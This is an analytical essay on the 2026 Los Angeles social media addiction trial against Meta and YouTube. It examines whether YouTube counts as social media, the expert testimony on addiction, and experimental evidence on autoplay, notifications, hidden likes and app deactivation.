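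Goodrow added that his own children spent five to six hours a day on "the platforms" and that this was "very good" for them. The ABA Journal, relaying a Law360 report, doesn't say how much of that time was on YouTube. The remark suggests that he believed heavy viewing was harmless, which is some evidence against a conscious disregard for children's safety, though it's no evidence that other people's children are safe.

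### Babysitters and slot machines

Tan and Kang write that the babysitter presentation showed how YouTube "courted children under the age of 4." They don't quote the comparison to a babysitter. Many parents hand a toddler a tablet so they can cook dinner, and an employee could have been describing that habit, encouraging it or both. K.G.M. began watching at 6, so the presentation concerned children younger than she was then.

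In the 2019 chart, employees listed the ages each service was for. YouTube Kids, a separate app for children, focused on ages 4 to 7. The main service was "Focused on Tweens and Beyond", from age 8, and also "available" to younger children. Rachel Lanier interprets the chart's arrows as a pipeline from one service to the other, but they might equally show what children do as they outgrow cartoons. Although she says users of the main service had to be over 13, YouTube could hardly have called viewing by 8-year-olds unforeseeable after drawing up the chart. K.G.M. was already about 13 by then, so the chart can't explain how she started using YouTube.

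The slot machine material comes from Harris's slides. Besides the phrase "attention casinos", they included a picture of a casino and the line "The house always wins", according to Tan and Kang. According to press accounts, the material compared "some" of Google's products to slot machines or a casino, without naming YouTube. Rachel Lanier's examples of unpredictable rewards are likes and comments that may or may not appear. YouTube has both, but so do many services that Google doesn't own.

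The slides therefore contain little evidence of how YouTube's engineers built autoplay or Shorts. Harris's warning would have been much more damaging if there had been evidence that YouTube's managers had read it.

### Television with comments

Li told the jury in his opening that nobody could call K.G.M.'s viewing social media addiction "when it's not social media and it's not an addiction," Huamani and Ortutay reported. He was less categorical at another point, saying "I'm not sure YouTube is social media," according to Daily Journal's *Google tells jurors plaintiff not addicted to YouTube in bellwether trial* (2026). He compared YouTube to on-demand entertainment apps, which he said people watch for as long as they choose, without a "compulsive social feedback loop" to keep them there.

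Goodrow supported this claim in his testimony, saying that YouTube, unlike Facebook and Snapchat, was not a forum for friends to connect or share vanishing messages. The argument is strong against part of K.G.M.'s case, because her lawyers attacked beauty filters only on Instagram, and a girl watching a cooking video is not seeking her classmates' approval of her appearance.

Mark Lanier had warned the jurors that the companies would say YouTube was "just a streaming service, a digital library", according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026).

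Meta's lawyer, Schmidt, unintentionally gave some support to YouTube's claim not to be social media. He presented an expert's count of how often K.G.M. liked, commented on or shared posts on four apps. TikTok accounted for 71% of these interactions, Snapchat for 15%, Instagram for 12% and YouTube for 2%. The figures suggest that K.G.M. rarely used YouTube to respond to other people. They don't measure how much she watched, because someone can watch videos for hours without tapping anything.

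Google held the same position after losing. Its spokesman José Castañeda called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site" (Michigan Public). The company filed its notice of appeal on July 13, 2026. *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026) describes the claim that YouTube is not social media as one of the company's core arguments at trial.

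But the jurors did not have to decide what kind of service YouTube was. The *Verdict Form* for YouTube refers to a "platform designer or operator" and never uses the term "social media". Jurors who agreed with Li that YouTube was not social media could still have found that it had designed autoplay carelessly. Kuhl took a similar view when she upheld the verdict. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she wrote that K.G.M. had presented a case that YouTube's "design architecture" had harmed her, a claim that could also be made against a streaming service.

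### Which features need a social network

The "social media" label is still useful for understanding how each feature could have harmed K.G.M., because some of the alleged effects depend on other people's reactions, while others would occur even if she were the only person on the site.

| Feature on YouTube | Closest equivalent in television or streaming | Does the alleged harm need other users' reactions? |
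|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | A streaming service's suggestions | No |
| Autoplay | The next episode starting | No |
| Shorts | Flicking through channels | No, though viewers can also like and comment |
| Notifications | A reminder that a program is on | Only for alerts about likes and replies |
| Subscriptions | Following a series | Only for a child who posts videos |
| Likes | Audience ratings | Mainly for a child who posts videos or comments |
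| Comments | None that is close | Yes |

Whether YouTube is social depends largely on whether a child posts. A child who only watches can subscribe to find the next episode and like a video to rate it. For a child who uploads videos, subscriptions and likes show how many people approve of her. Television doesn't let a 9-year-old broadcast her own videos and see how many strangers liked them, so YouTube was quite unlike television for K.G.M., who had uploaded hundreds of videos as a child and cared about her subscriber count.

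This evidence counts for less than it seems to, because Kuhl's pretrial rulings treated the plaintiffs' claims as being about notifications and other design features, not the display of like counts, and other users' comments were third-party content. Autoplay, the endless feed and notifications could most clearly support liability against YouTube, and the first two don't need a social network. Li's argument was therefore most persuasive about the social features, which mattered least to YouTube's liability.

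He had better answers about autoplay itself, including data showing that it accounted for about 4 of the 29 minutes a day K.G.M. had spent on YouTube since 2020. But those 4 minutes don't include videos she chose from YouTube's recommendations, which could have kept her watching without autoplay.

The comparison with television also raises a problem for K.G.M.'s side. Netflix and its rivals recommend programs and start the next episode automatically. If YouTube was careless to use those features, a child who stays up all night watching a cartoon series might have a similar claim against those services. Her lawyers could reply that YouTube's supply of videos is effectively endless, unlike even a long series, and that Shorts has no real counterpart on most streaming services. A jury could reasonably think these differences of degree are large enough to matter for a 6-year-old.

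### Documents from the federal case

Some of the strongest evidence against the "not social media" defense comes from the federal litigation in Oakland, and no account of the Los Angeles trial reports that the jury saw it. Tech Oversight's *YouTube* (2026), a campaign group's selection of exhibits from the Oakland case, quotes an internal strategy document: "YouTube no longer SMP if we remove social features." SMP evidently stands for "social media platform". Whoever wrote the line assumed that YouTube was one, though the line may refer to how regulators would classify the company.

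The group also quotes an April 2018 presentation by YouTube's user researchers on how watching videos affects well-being. The presentation describes autoplay and recommendations as "tricks to encourage binge-watching" and compares the effect of short videos to a "quick fix" of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. MLex's *YouTube 'stickiness' result of interactive nature of platform, internal presentation says* (2025) covers what appears to be the same presentation, in which staff attributed the site's "stickiness" to its interactive nature. Because broadcast television isn't interactive, this contradicts the television comparison more directly than the word "tricks" does.

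In October 2025, before the trial, K.G.M.'s lawyers showed Kuhl similar YouTube documents, which said that people who watch videos to lift their mood quickly can become addicted, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). Lanier showed Goodrow documents on outside research that may have included the 2018 presentation, but the reports of Goodrow's testimony don't identify them.

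Another 2018 document contains an estimate that about 10% of YouTube's users aged 13 to 24, or 32 million people, habitually watched for more than two hours a day. This figure measures heavy use rather than loss of control. Product managers addressed loss of control more directly in an August 2024 draft on teenagers' well-being. They listed "prolonged unintentional use" as a concern and wrote that such concerns were "loudest" about short videos, partly because of their "infinite feed experience."

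The quoted words from the draft describe where concerns were greatest but give no test of the cause, so they don't support Tech Oversight's description of the draft as an admission that the feed directly causes teenagers to lose sleep. They do show that YouTube's staff worried about a feature that works without friends or followers. But the draft dates from a year after K.G.M. sued, so it can't show what the company knew while she was a child.

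### YouTube as a "gateway"

In his closing argument, Lanier linked the two companies by calling YouTube K.G.M.'s "gateway". According to Szczepanski, he argued that it had created habits and vulnerabilities that later made Instagram so powerful in her life. This theory doesn't depend on YouTube being a social network, since a child could get used to watching recommended videos for long sessions and then carry the habit over to an app where her friends were.

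Google answered that her use of YouTube had peaked when she was young and then declined. That decline could mean that her habit had moved to Instagram or that she had outgrown YouTube. The order in which she joined the apps can't show which explanation is right, because many American children watch YouTube before they open an Instagram account, and most of them don't develop K.G.M.'s problems.

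## Expert testimony on whether social media can addict

Lanier's "gateway" argument assumed that a child can become addicted to an app. The plaintiffs in the California proceeding offered 11 experts on general causation, the question of whether that can happen to anyone. The companies asked Kuhl to exclude all of them. At a hearing on September 17, 2025, their lawyers indicated that excluding the experts could end hundreds of cases, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress* (2025). Kuhl suggested that users might be able to prove harm without experts, but she never had to decide that question, because five days later she let 10 of the 11 testify.

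### What an expert may tell a California jury

Kuhl applied *Sargon v. University of Southern California*, a 2012 California Supreme Court decision. Under *Sargon*, a judge must exclude an expert's opinion if it relies on the wrong kind of material, if the material doesn't support it, or if it is speculation. The judge does not decide which side's experts are right. Clough compares the *Sargon* standard to *Daubert*, the standard federal judges use.

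In a Los Angeles Superior Court ruling on September 22, 2025, Judge Kuhl discussed two appeals about how much evidence experts need to testify about causation. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a trial judge had excluded experts who linked a worker's lymphoma to diesel exhaust because no study had drawn that conclusion. The appeals court reversed, holding that experts may combine many imperfect studies and use their judgment to infer causation from an association. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), an expert could not testify that a diabetes drug caused heart failure because he had relied on a single clinical trial, whose own researchers had warned that the result might be a false positive. Most of the social media experts had reviewed a wide range of studies, so their position was closer to that of the experts in *Garner*.

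To establish general causation, the plaintiffs' experts had to show only that the design of the apps can cause a type of harm in young people, or in some group of them, not that posts and videos are harmless. Judge Kuhl barred the psychiatrist Kara Bagot from giving opinions on what the companies intended, and barred both her and the researcher Gary Goldfield from telling jurors what the companies "knew or should have known." Arturo Béjar could testify as an expert that features encourage excessive use, but not that they cause depression or eating disorders, because he is an engineer. Kuhl excluded Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats self-harm, as a general causation expert. She had long clinical experience but had not reviewed the research systematically, and the plaintiffs could not identify a method connecting features such as notifications to her patients' injuries.

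The companies objected that the studies measured the effects of apps and posts together. Kuhl replied that many studies had found links to poor mental health whatever the participants were viewing, which "tends to suggest that the harms are content neutral." This is the weakest step in her ruling, because a study that ignores content can't rule it out as the cause. If most teenage girls' feeds are full of idealized bodies, for example, a study that counts only hours of use will find a link to unhappiness even if the pictures cause all the harm. But Kuhl was deciding only whether jurors could hear the experts, and she left the companies free to make this point at trial.

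### Lembke's definition of addiction

Anna Lembke was the first witness K.G.M.'s lawyers called. She told the jury that people are addicted when they compulsively keep taking a substance or repeating a behavior even though it harms them or someone else, Fox Business reported. Her pretrial report condenses the official criteria for drug and alcohol disorders into four Cs:

- **Control:** using more than intended, or being unable to cut back.
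- **Compulsion:** being preoccupied with using, against a conscious wish to stop.
- **Craving:** physical or mental states of wanting.
- **Consequences:** continuing in spite of the problems that result, including the loss of other activities.

She also considers tolerance (needing more to get the same effect) and withdrawal (distress when the person stops). A patient doesn't need to show every sign.

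Long hours alone don't meet this definition. Macquarie University's *Zuckerberg borrows Big Tobacco playbook in landmark social media addiction trial* reports Mosseri's argument that even 16 hours on Instagram in one day did not show addiction. He was right about a single day by Lembke's criteria, but any clinician would want to know about the person's use on other days.

The companies argued before trial that Lembke's definition of addiction would cover almost any pleasure. At her deposition, a lawyer asked whether someone who runs every other day and becomes irritable after missing a run is addicted. Lembke said no, because nothing suggested a loss of control or harmful consequences, and irritability alone was not enough. Her definition does exclude ordinary enthusiasm, but it has no fixed threshold, so two careful clinicians could disagree about a teenager who loses some sleep and argues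 with her parents about her phone.

Lembke told jurors that it is "very uncommon" for a child to recognize an addiction. According to Claims Journal, she said teenagers "have poor insight generally on their addiction" and are usually reluctant to get treatment. That matches common experience with alcohol, but it makes a diagnosis harder to disprove. If a girl's denial is only weak evidence against addiction, the clinician needs good evidence from elsewhere, such as repeated failures to cut back.

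Psychiatric Times (2026) describes research in which social media users overestimated how addicted they were, and those who thought themselves more addicted felt less able to control their use. Many people with ordinary habits may call themselves addicts while a child with a serious problem denies it, so neither group's own description is a reliable diagnosis.

### The shared pathway in the brain

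According to Lembke, all addictive substances and behaviors act on the same reward pathway in the brain. She described the process, which involves dopamine, roughly as follows:

1. A drug or rewarding behavior temporarily increases dopamine activity in the pathway.
2. The brain compensates by producing less dopamine and reducing the number of receptors that respond to it.
3. With repeated use, a vulnerable person can develop a lasting dopamine deficit. Pleasure becomes harder to feel and pain easier.
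4. The person now uses the drug or repeats the behavior to escape withdrawal, and no longer mainly to feel good.

In her view, social media fits this account because people innately need one another, and the apps supply contact in unusually large, novel and unpredictable doses. She told the jury that Instagram "drugifies human connection." She added that someone addicted to one thing is much more vulnerable to other addictions, which supported Lanier's gateway theory.

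The companies objected that Lembke had not relied on any study measuring how much dopamine people release while using social media. Kuhl called such a study "non-existent" and allowed Lembke to reason by analogy with other addictions. Lembke answered that doctors diagnose addiction from patterns of behavior, not with brain scans or blood tests. That is a good defense of the diagnosis, but it also means that the dopamine account explains the behavior without independently confirming it. A juror could accept that some teenagers use Instagram compulsively while doubting steps 2 and 3.

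Goldfield's report offers more direct evidence from brain-imaging studies in which likes and positive comments activated reward regions, in some cases more strongly than money or appetizing food. But these regions also respond to things people enjoy without becoming addicted, so the studies mainly confirm that approval is rewarding.

The neuroscientist Eva Telzer, another of the plaintiffs' experts, worked on a 2023 study that followed teenagers over time. Those who habitually checked social media became more responsive to the prospect of social feedback, while the others became less responsive. This could be because checking changes the brain, or because children who were already becoming more sensitive to their peers check more often. Telzer told the New York Times, "We can't make causal claims that social media is changing the brain." In her deposition for the litigation, she said that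 newer and more rigorous studies had since established a causal link between social media use and depression.

### Adolescents and the Stanford clinic

Lembke compared the prefrontal cortex, which helps people restrain impulses, to a car's brakes. The prefrontal cortex isn't fully developed until about 25, and teenagers have less communication between the "brakes and accelerator", Daily Journal quotes her as saying. This makes them more prone to risk-taking and addiction. She said that anyone can become addicted with enough exposure, but that a child who feels unsupported or suffers verbal abuse at home would naturally turn to something soothing.

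Teenagers are more vulnerable than adults to any temptation, including harmless ones, because their prefrontal cortex is unfinished. This is a reason for companies to take more care with teenagers, but it doesn't help to show that an app is addictive.

Lembke also said that about 40% of patients at the adolescent recovery clinic at Stanford, her own institution, now come with social media addiction (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial*). The clinic has mostly treated alcohol and drug problems. The figure is useful evidence that some teenagers' social media use is serious enough to bring them to specialists.

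The share of a clinic's patients who have a social media problem is poor evidence of how common the problem is, because a clinic's patients are a selected group. If 20 of 50 patients have the problem, the share is 40% whether the area has 30 such teenagers or 3,000. The share can also grow without any new cases. If a clinic has 20 social media patients and its drug and alcohol patients fall from 60 to 30, the social media share rises from 25% to 40%. Stanford's clinic may also attract families who have heard of Lembke, whose 2021 book *Dopamine Nation* discusses compulsive use of digital media.

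The figure doesn't identify a cause either. Some patients may have started using social media heavily because they were depressed, and a count of patients can't show which design features, if any, kept them online.

### Bagot on features and illness

Bagot, who specializes in adolescent addiction, testified on four days between February 27 and March 4. Much of her testimony concerned K.G.M., but she also gave a general opinion that the apps' features exploit the weaknesses of adolescence and lead some children to overuse them. She said that overuse and addiction then cause or worsen depression, anxiety, eating disorders and other psychiatric problems. Kuhl had cited Bagot's opinion on autoplay in the November 2025 Los Angeles Superior Court order that sent K.G.M.'s case to trial.

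Other experts in the California proceeding filed reports on the same question. The table lists their opinions alongside Bagot's, but not all of these experts necessarily testified at K.G.M.'s trial.

| Feature | How it is supposed to work | Result | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | Adds to the addictive nature of the app | Compulsive use | Bagot |
| Infinite scroll | Takes away cues to stop | Excessive use | Goldfield |
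| Notifications | Deliver rewards unpredictably | Frequent checking | Goldfield |
| Likes and comments | Give intense pleasure | Addictive use | Ramin Mojtabai, psychiatrist |
| Recommendations | Amplify whatever holds a user's attention | Compulsive use | Telzer |
| Beauty filters | Let users alter pictures of themselves | Poorer body image | Drew Cingel, communication researcher |

Only the filters lead directly to a psychological harm. The other five features lead to too much use, so K.G.M.'s side also needed evidence that too much use makes children ill. Mojtabai names lost sleep and unfavorable comparisons with other people as two ways this can happen. Sleep is the better argument under Kuhl's rules because a child awake at 1 a.m. loses sleep whatever is on the screen, while comparisons depend heavily on what other people have posted.

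Bagot's opinion was harder to apply to YouTube. She acknowledged at her deposition that some people use it in ways that aren't like social media. Kuhl concluded that a plaintiff would have to show harm from YouTube's "social media features", not just from watching videos. This requirement helped Li, who wanted jurors to see K.G.M. as a viewer. It was also stricter than the verdict form, whose questions referred only to the design or operation of YouTube.

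The companies complained that the experts treated all the apps alike. Dimitri Christakis, a pediatrician who edits a leading medical journal, answered that doctors warn people about cigarettes without studying each brand separately. All cigarettes contain nicotine, so the comparison works for features that the apps share, such as an endless feed. It works less well for the apps as a whole, because some features, such as Instagram's beauty filters, have never been on YouTube.

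### How far the studies establish a cause

Much of the research is correlational, as Project Myst was. Christakis cited a federal survey of high school students in his report, in which frequent social media users had a 35% higher risk of persistent sadness and a 21% higher risk of seriously considering suicide. He accepted that the survey could not prove that social media caused these problems, since sad teenagers may turn to it. He thought it more likely that social media use and distress make each other worse, and gave the example of a child who searches for self-harm videos and then sees more of them. This explanation is plausible, but the harm in his example comes largely from the videos, for which the companies are not liable.

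The size of the effect is also in dispute. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who wrote a report for the plaintiffs, discusses a 2019 study by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski that found a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and well-being. Squaring it gives 0.003, so differences in hours account for about 0.3% of the variation in well-being. Twenge says Orben and Przybylski considered this too small to matter.

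But a correlation can be small even when a few people are seriously harmed. Suppose addiction lowers the well-being of 2% of teenagers by half a standard deviation, a moderate amount, and doesn't affect the rest. The correlation between addiction and well-being would be only about −0.07. General causation requires harm only to some group of young people, so the low correlation doesn't defeat K.G.M.'s case, though it does count against the idea that social media explains most teenage unhappiness.

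Bagot relied partly on the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, where she is an investigator. The study has followed nearly 12,000 children since 2016, when they were 9 or 10. *Social Media Is Changing Children's Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that she told the jury about 25% to 30% of these young people are addicted to social media. Psychiatric Times gives a range of 5% to 20% for teenagers from other studies, and quotes an expert who thinks addiction in the classic sense may affect only a small group.

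The difference may be mostly one of definition. At her deposition, Bagot said she regarded "addiction," "overuse," "problematic use" and "compulsive use" as equivalent. If her 25% to 30% includes everyone with problematic use, it can't also be the share whose condition resembles alcoholism. In court she listed problematic use and addiction separately, so it is less clear what the figure measures.

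Two days after the trial began, researchers published results from the same project showing that problematic social media use was associated with later depressive symptoms, suicidal behavior, poor sleep and drug or alcohol use. Because the use came before the outcomes, this is better evidence than a single survey, but something else, such as conflict at home, could still have caused both.

Goldfield, Mojtabai and Twenge tried to infer causation from association using the Bradford Hill criteria. The nine criteria include how strong and consistent a link is, whether the supposed cause comes first, and whether more exposure brings more harm. Epidemiologists use them widely, but they guide judgment and don't produce a score, so experts who agree about every study can still disagree about whether the link is causal.

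### Addiction, use disorder or problematic use

Social media addiction isn't listed in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the main American guide to psychiatric diagnoses, or in the World Health Organization's equivalent, the ICD-11. Lembke conceded both points before trial. *Social Media Contributed To Mental Health Issues, Jury Hears* (Clough, 2026) reports that a therapist who had treated K.G.M. also acknowledged that her field doesn't formally recognize the diagnosis.

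Sonia Krishna, a child psychiatrist who testified for the defense, went further and objected to the word "addiction." She called it stigmatizing and said that the DSM doesn't use it for other diagnoses either. "They're called use disorders," she told the jury, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff’s Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media*. Krishna is right about the terminology, and Lembke's own report makes the same point. But this doesn't help the defense much, because people can be addicted to alcohol even though the DSM calls the diagnosis "alcohol use disorder."

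More importantly, the DSM has no entry for social media addiction under any name, so psychiatrists have not agreed on how many symptoms a patient must have, or for how long. That makes it easier for one study to count 5% of teenagers as having the condition and another 20%. The condition could still exist without an entry. The DSM classified compulsive gambling as a problem of impulse control until 2013, when a new edition placed it beside drug and alcohol disorders, although the gamblers' behavior had not changed.

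Lembke and Bagot claimed more official support than they had. Lembke wrote in her report that recognized authorities have "accepted and validated" social media addiction as a psychiatric condition, and Bagot told the jury, "The APA recognizes social media addiction." The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the DSM, describes social media addiction in its public information and warns that children's excessive use could develop into a behavioral addiction, but it has not made the condition a formal diagnosis.

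| Body or publication | Position |
|---|---|
| American Psychiatric Association | Describes social media addiction for the public but does not list it in the DSM |
| World Health Organization | Lists gambling and gaming disorders in the ICD-11, but no social media disorder |
| National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2024 | Research does not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health "at the population level" |
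| Review co-written by Telzer, 2025 | Links between adolescents' use and well-being are "inconclusive" |
| Psychiatric Times, June 2026 | Contrasts social media with gambling and gaming, which have formal diagnoses |

The DSM lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further study, a more cautious position than Psychiatric Times suggests.

The National Academies' conclusion is consistent with Zuckerberg's testimony and contradicts Bagot's view that researchers have reached a consensus. It seriously weakens claims about a whole generation, but it weakens K.G.M.'s claim less, because an app could injure one child in fifty without visibly changing the health of the population. Telzer's 2025 review is more awkward for the plaintiffs because she is one of their own experts. Kuhl noted that the review had five authors and may not express all of Telzer's views, but allowed the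 companies to question Telzer about it.

The companies preferred the term "problematic use." Lembke told jurors that Meta used "Problematic Internet Use" internally as a synonym for addiction and was "working hard not to call it addiction." That testimony came close to an opinion about Meta's knowledge and motives, a subject on which Kuhl had restricted other experts' testimony. Jurors also watched a recorded deposition of Elena Davis, a Meta manager who had presented research in 2018 that disputed claims of social media addiction. She had suggested changing the "addiction narrative" to distinguish social media from substance abuse. Her suggestion could easily have been both a public relations strategy and a sincere scientific position.

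### What cross-examination established

Swift reports that Meta's lawyer challenged Lembke's honesty and brought up her reading of vampire romance novels with graphic sex scenes. Most of this was an attack on the witness, since her taste in books has no bearing on Instagram, but her compulsive reading was relevant. Lembke had described it in *Dopamine Nation*, and novels have no autoplay or notifications. If people can read novels compulsively, compulsive use doesn't require the features that K.G.M. blamed.

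Lembke had addressed a version of this argument at her deposition. She said that people who become addicted to YouTube usually start with a certain type of video, but that "very quickly the medium will overtake the significance of the content itself," and they end up watching videos they never meant to watch. This reasonably describes how a feed differs from a novel, though she based it on her clinical experience rather than a comparison of the two.

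Schmidt had more success questioning Bagot. He told her that she had never diagnosed one of her own adolescent patients with social media addiction, and she did not dispute it. She said she typically avoids the word "addiction" with children because she doesn't want them to feel stigmatized. Her explanation is credible, and Krishna gave the same reason for avoiding the term. But Bagot still had no record of making this diagnosis in ordinary practice before lawyers asked her to.

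Krishna said that teenagers who use social media too much are usually trying to cope with an underlying psychiatric disorder, and that the compulsive use usually goes away when she treats the disorder. If she is right, much of the correlation in the surveys exists because illness leads to social media use. Lanier established that Krishna had no fellowship training in addiction, although she treats patients with addiction disorders. Her evidence also has the same weakness as Lembke's 40% figure, because teenagers who see a psychiatrist are likely to have a psychiatric disorder whether or not it explains their use of social media.

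In her deposition, Bagot conceded that she couldn't name "offhand" any study that had shown two groups the same posts and videos but given them different features. She said this was mainly because content and features are "intertwined." She also said that researchers can't run a double-blind trial of social media, in which neither the participants nor the scientists know who is using it. Blinding is difficult, but researchers can still randomly choose which users lose autoplay or notifications and compare them with everyone else.

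## What experiments on the same features show

Bagot could not name an experiment in which only the features differed. A few experiments come close, but most of them measured how long people watched rather than how they felt. The largest experiments on mood removed a whole app, which took away its features, its posts and contact with friends at the same time.

### Endless feeds and recommendations

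The newest test of infinite scroll compared three ways of interrupting it. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) followed 104 people for seven days on four major short-video platforms. When a participant had been scrolling continuously, one of three interruptions began: an ordinary pop-up, an on-screen interruption that grew stronger over as long as three and a half minutes, or one that did the same through touch. Every participant experienced all three.

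The type of interruption made a substantial difference for highly impulsive people, and the plain pop-up worked best. This suggests that some users respond much more strongly than others to the same design change. But the experiment compared interruptions with each other, not an endless feed with one that stops, so its results don't measure how much time infinite scroll adds.

Two other 2026 experiments tested recommendations. *Every Article Deserves a Video* describes one of them, a 10-day test by the video company Dailymotion on publishers' web pages, with tens of millions of visitors in each group. Some visitors saw videos matched to the article they were reading, and others saw random ones. The first group watched for 19% longer per visitor. Visitors had to press play themselves, so autoplay can't explain the difference.

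The second experiment, *WatchLens* (2026), was much smaller. Its 30 participants tried two systems for suggesting the next video, one favoring similar videos and the other more varied ones. Median total watch time was about 18 minutes with similar videos and under 12 minutes with varied ones. Participants also went straight from one video to another 73% of the time when the suggestions were similar, compared with 66% when they were varied.

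Both experiments support the claim that recommendation software can keep people watching longer. But they would have helped K.G.M.'s case less than it might seem, because the software changed which videos people saw, and Kuhl had ruled out liability for recommending third-party content. People may also have watched longer because they liked the videos more. All three studies came out in July or August 2026, after the Los Angeles verdict.

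### Autoplay and notifications

The most direct test of autoplay took place on Netflix in the summer of 2023. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 American adults who regularly watched Netflix. The researchers randomly assigned half to turn autoplay off and half to leave it on for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting, and participants supplied their viewing records from Netflix, so the results didn't depend on anyone's memory.

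Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by an estimated 21 minutes a day and shortened the average session by 17.6 minutes. It also lengthened the gap between programs by about 24 seconds. Before the experiment, participants watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes.

The daily figure reflects a smaller increase in viewing in the group without autoplay, not a decrease. Both groups watched more during the study than before it, perhaps because they were thinking about Netflix. The change in session length is easier to interpret, since sessions stayed about the same with autoplay on and became nearly a third shorter without it. The researchers found no clear effect on how soon people came back for another session, which fits the idea that autoplay delays stopping while other features bring people back.

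Before the study, 95% of participants said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Most of them may have been right, but the setting still affected their viewing. Feeling in control is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't affect a user.

The experiment also shows a problem with Google's figure of 4 minutes a day for K.G.M.'s autoplay viewing. She might have chosen some of those videos anyway, so the figure could overstate the time autoplay added. But if autoplay kept her on YouTube long enough to choose another video, the figure leaves out that extra viewing. Measuring the full effect requires comparing her viewing with autoplay to her viewing, or that of similar people, without it.

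Netflix is an imperfect stand-in for YouTube. Television series made up about 86% of participants' viewing time, and someone watching a series often wants the next episode. YouTube viewers may want the next video less, which could make autoplay either more intrusive or easier to resist. The participants were also adults, and the viewing records couldn't show whether watching less improved anyone's sleep or mood. Participants disagreed about whether they were better off without autoplay.

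An older Netflix experiment tested the effect of sending notifications rather than silencing them. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reanalyzes data from about 2,000 members over roughly a week. Each day, a member might or might not receive a push message, such as a reminder that a show had come out, and Netflix recorded whether the member played a video for a meaningful amount of time that day. The estimated effect of a message was 0.17. If Netflix scored viewing as yes or no, that means about 17 more days with viewing for every 100 days on which a member got a message.

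The Netflix test supports the claim that notifications bring people back. Because chance helped determine who got a message, it avoids a weakness in the 2019 Facebook survey, where people who received more notifications also sent more messages. But a reminder about a new show is different from an alert that a classmate has liked a photo, and a week of extra viewing doesn't show that anyone became unable to stop.

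### Hidden likes and beauty filters

Meta tested hiding like counts in 2019 and 2020 under the name Project Daisy. Only the person who shared a post could see how many likes it had. Meta wanted to find out, among other things, whether this would make teenagers less anxious about how their posts were doing.

Users in Instagram's test of hiding likes cared less about likes, and some noticed good effects on themselves and others. But in a 2020 slide for Zuckerberg, employees wrote, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." The Wall Street Journal reported the slide, and Screenagers, a documentary project about children and technology, quotes it. Screenagers' writer could not find out whether Instagram had chosen at random whose likes to hide. If it hadn't, differences between the groups could have hidden a real effect or been mistaken for one.

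Instagram said publicly in 2021 that some people really liked having like counts hidden and others really didn't, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. The company then made hiding likes optional. Its internal figures also showed that revenue fell about 1% during the test, with a margin of error nearly as large, so Meta had a commercial reason to hesitate as well as a lukewarm response from users.

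Project Daisy is evidence that public like counts don't greatly harm the average user. It is weaker evidence about K.G.M.'s experience, because Meta hid the counts only from other users. A girl waiting for approval could still watch her own count rise and get an alert for each like.

The evidence on filters was expert opinion. The Tech Oversight Project's *Historic Zuckerberg Testimony Exposes The Truth* (2026), a campaign group's press release, says all of Meta's experts agreed that Instagram should ban beauty filters. To test this view, researchers could randomly assign girls to see their own faces with or without a filter and ask how they felt about their appearance. Even a clear result might show only a brief change in mood. Linking filters to a lasting condition such as body dysmorphia would require following the girls for much longer.

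### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

The largest experiment on leaving social media took place before the 2020 US presidential election, but its results on mood came out only in 2025. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on either Facebook or Instagram. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

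The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the app for six weeks and the others $25 to stay off for the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five additional weeks away. Afterward, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the answers into an index.

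| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Reduction in use of the app | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
| Reduction in total time on phone apps | 9 minutes a day | No clear reduction |
| Improvement in the mood index | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| Where the improvement would move a person at the 50th percentile | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
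| Statistically significant after adjustment for testing many outcomes | Yes | No |

A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary. The average improvement across both apps was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often", with the other 96 not changing. For comparison, the researchers use a review of 419 trials of psychological treatments, which found an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook helped about 22% as much, and leaving Instagram about 15% as much.

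The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result was not statistically significant after adjustment, which is a good reason not to treat it as settled. But the adjustment covered 61 outcomes, most of them political, because the experiment was mainly about the election. Someone interested only in mood from the start could reasonably look at the unadjusted result, which chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time.

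The effect of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, enough to move a typical woman in the group from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This group was the closest to K.G.M. in age and sex, and its result fits her lawyers' case better than any other in the study. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the difference in effect between the groups fell slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

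People who left Instagram moved all of the time they saved to other phone apps, including TikTok and YouTube, so the experiment compared Instagram with other apps, not with going outdoors or sleeping. If endless feeds cause harm on every app, this comparison would miss much of the harm, because participants swapped one endless feed for another. The improvement in mood may reflect whatever is different about Instagram, which could be its design, its pictures or the people on it.

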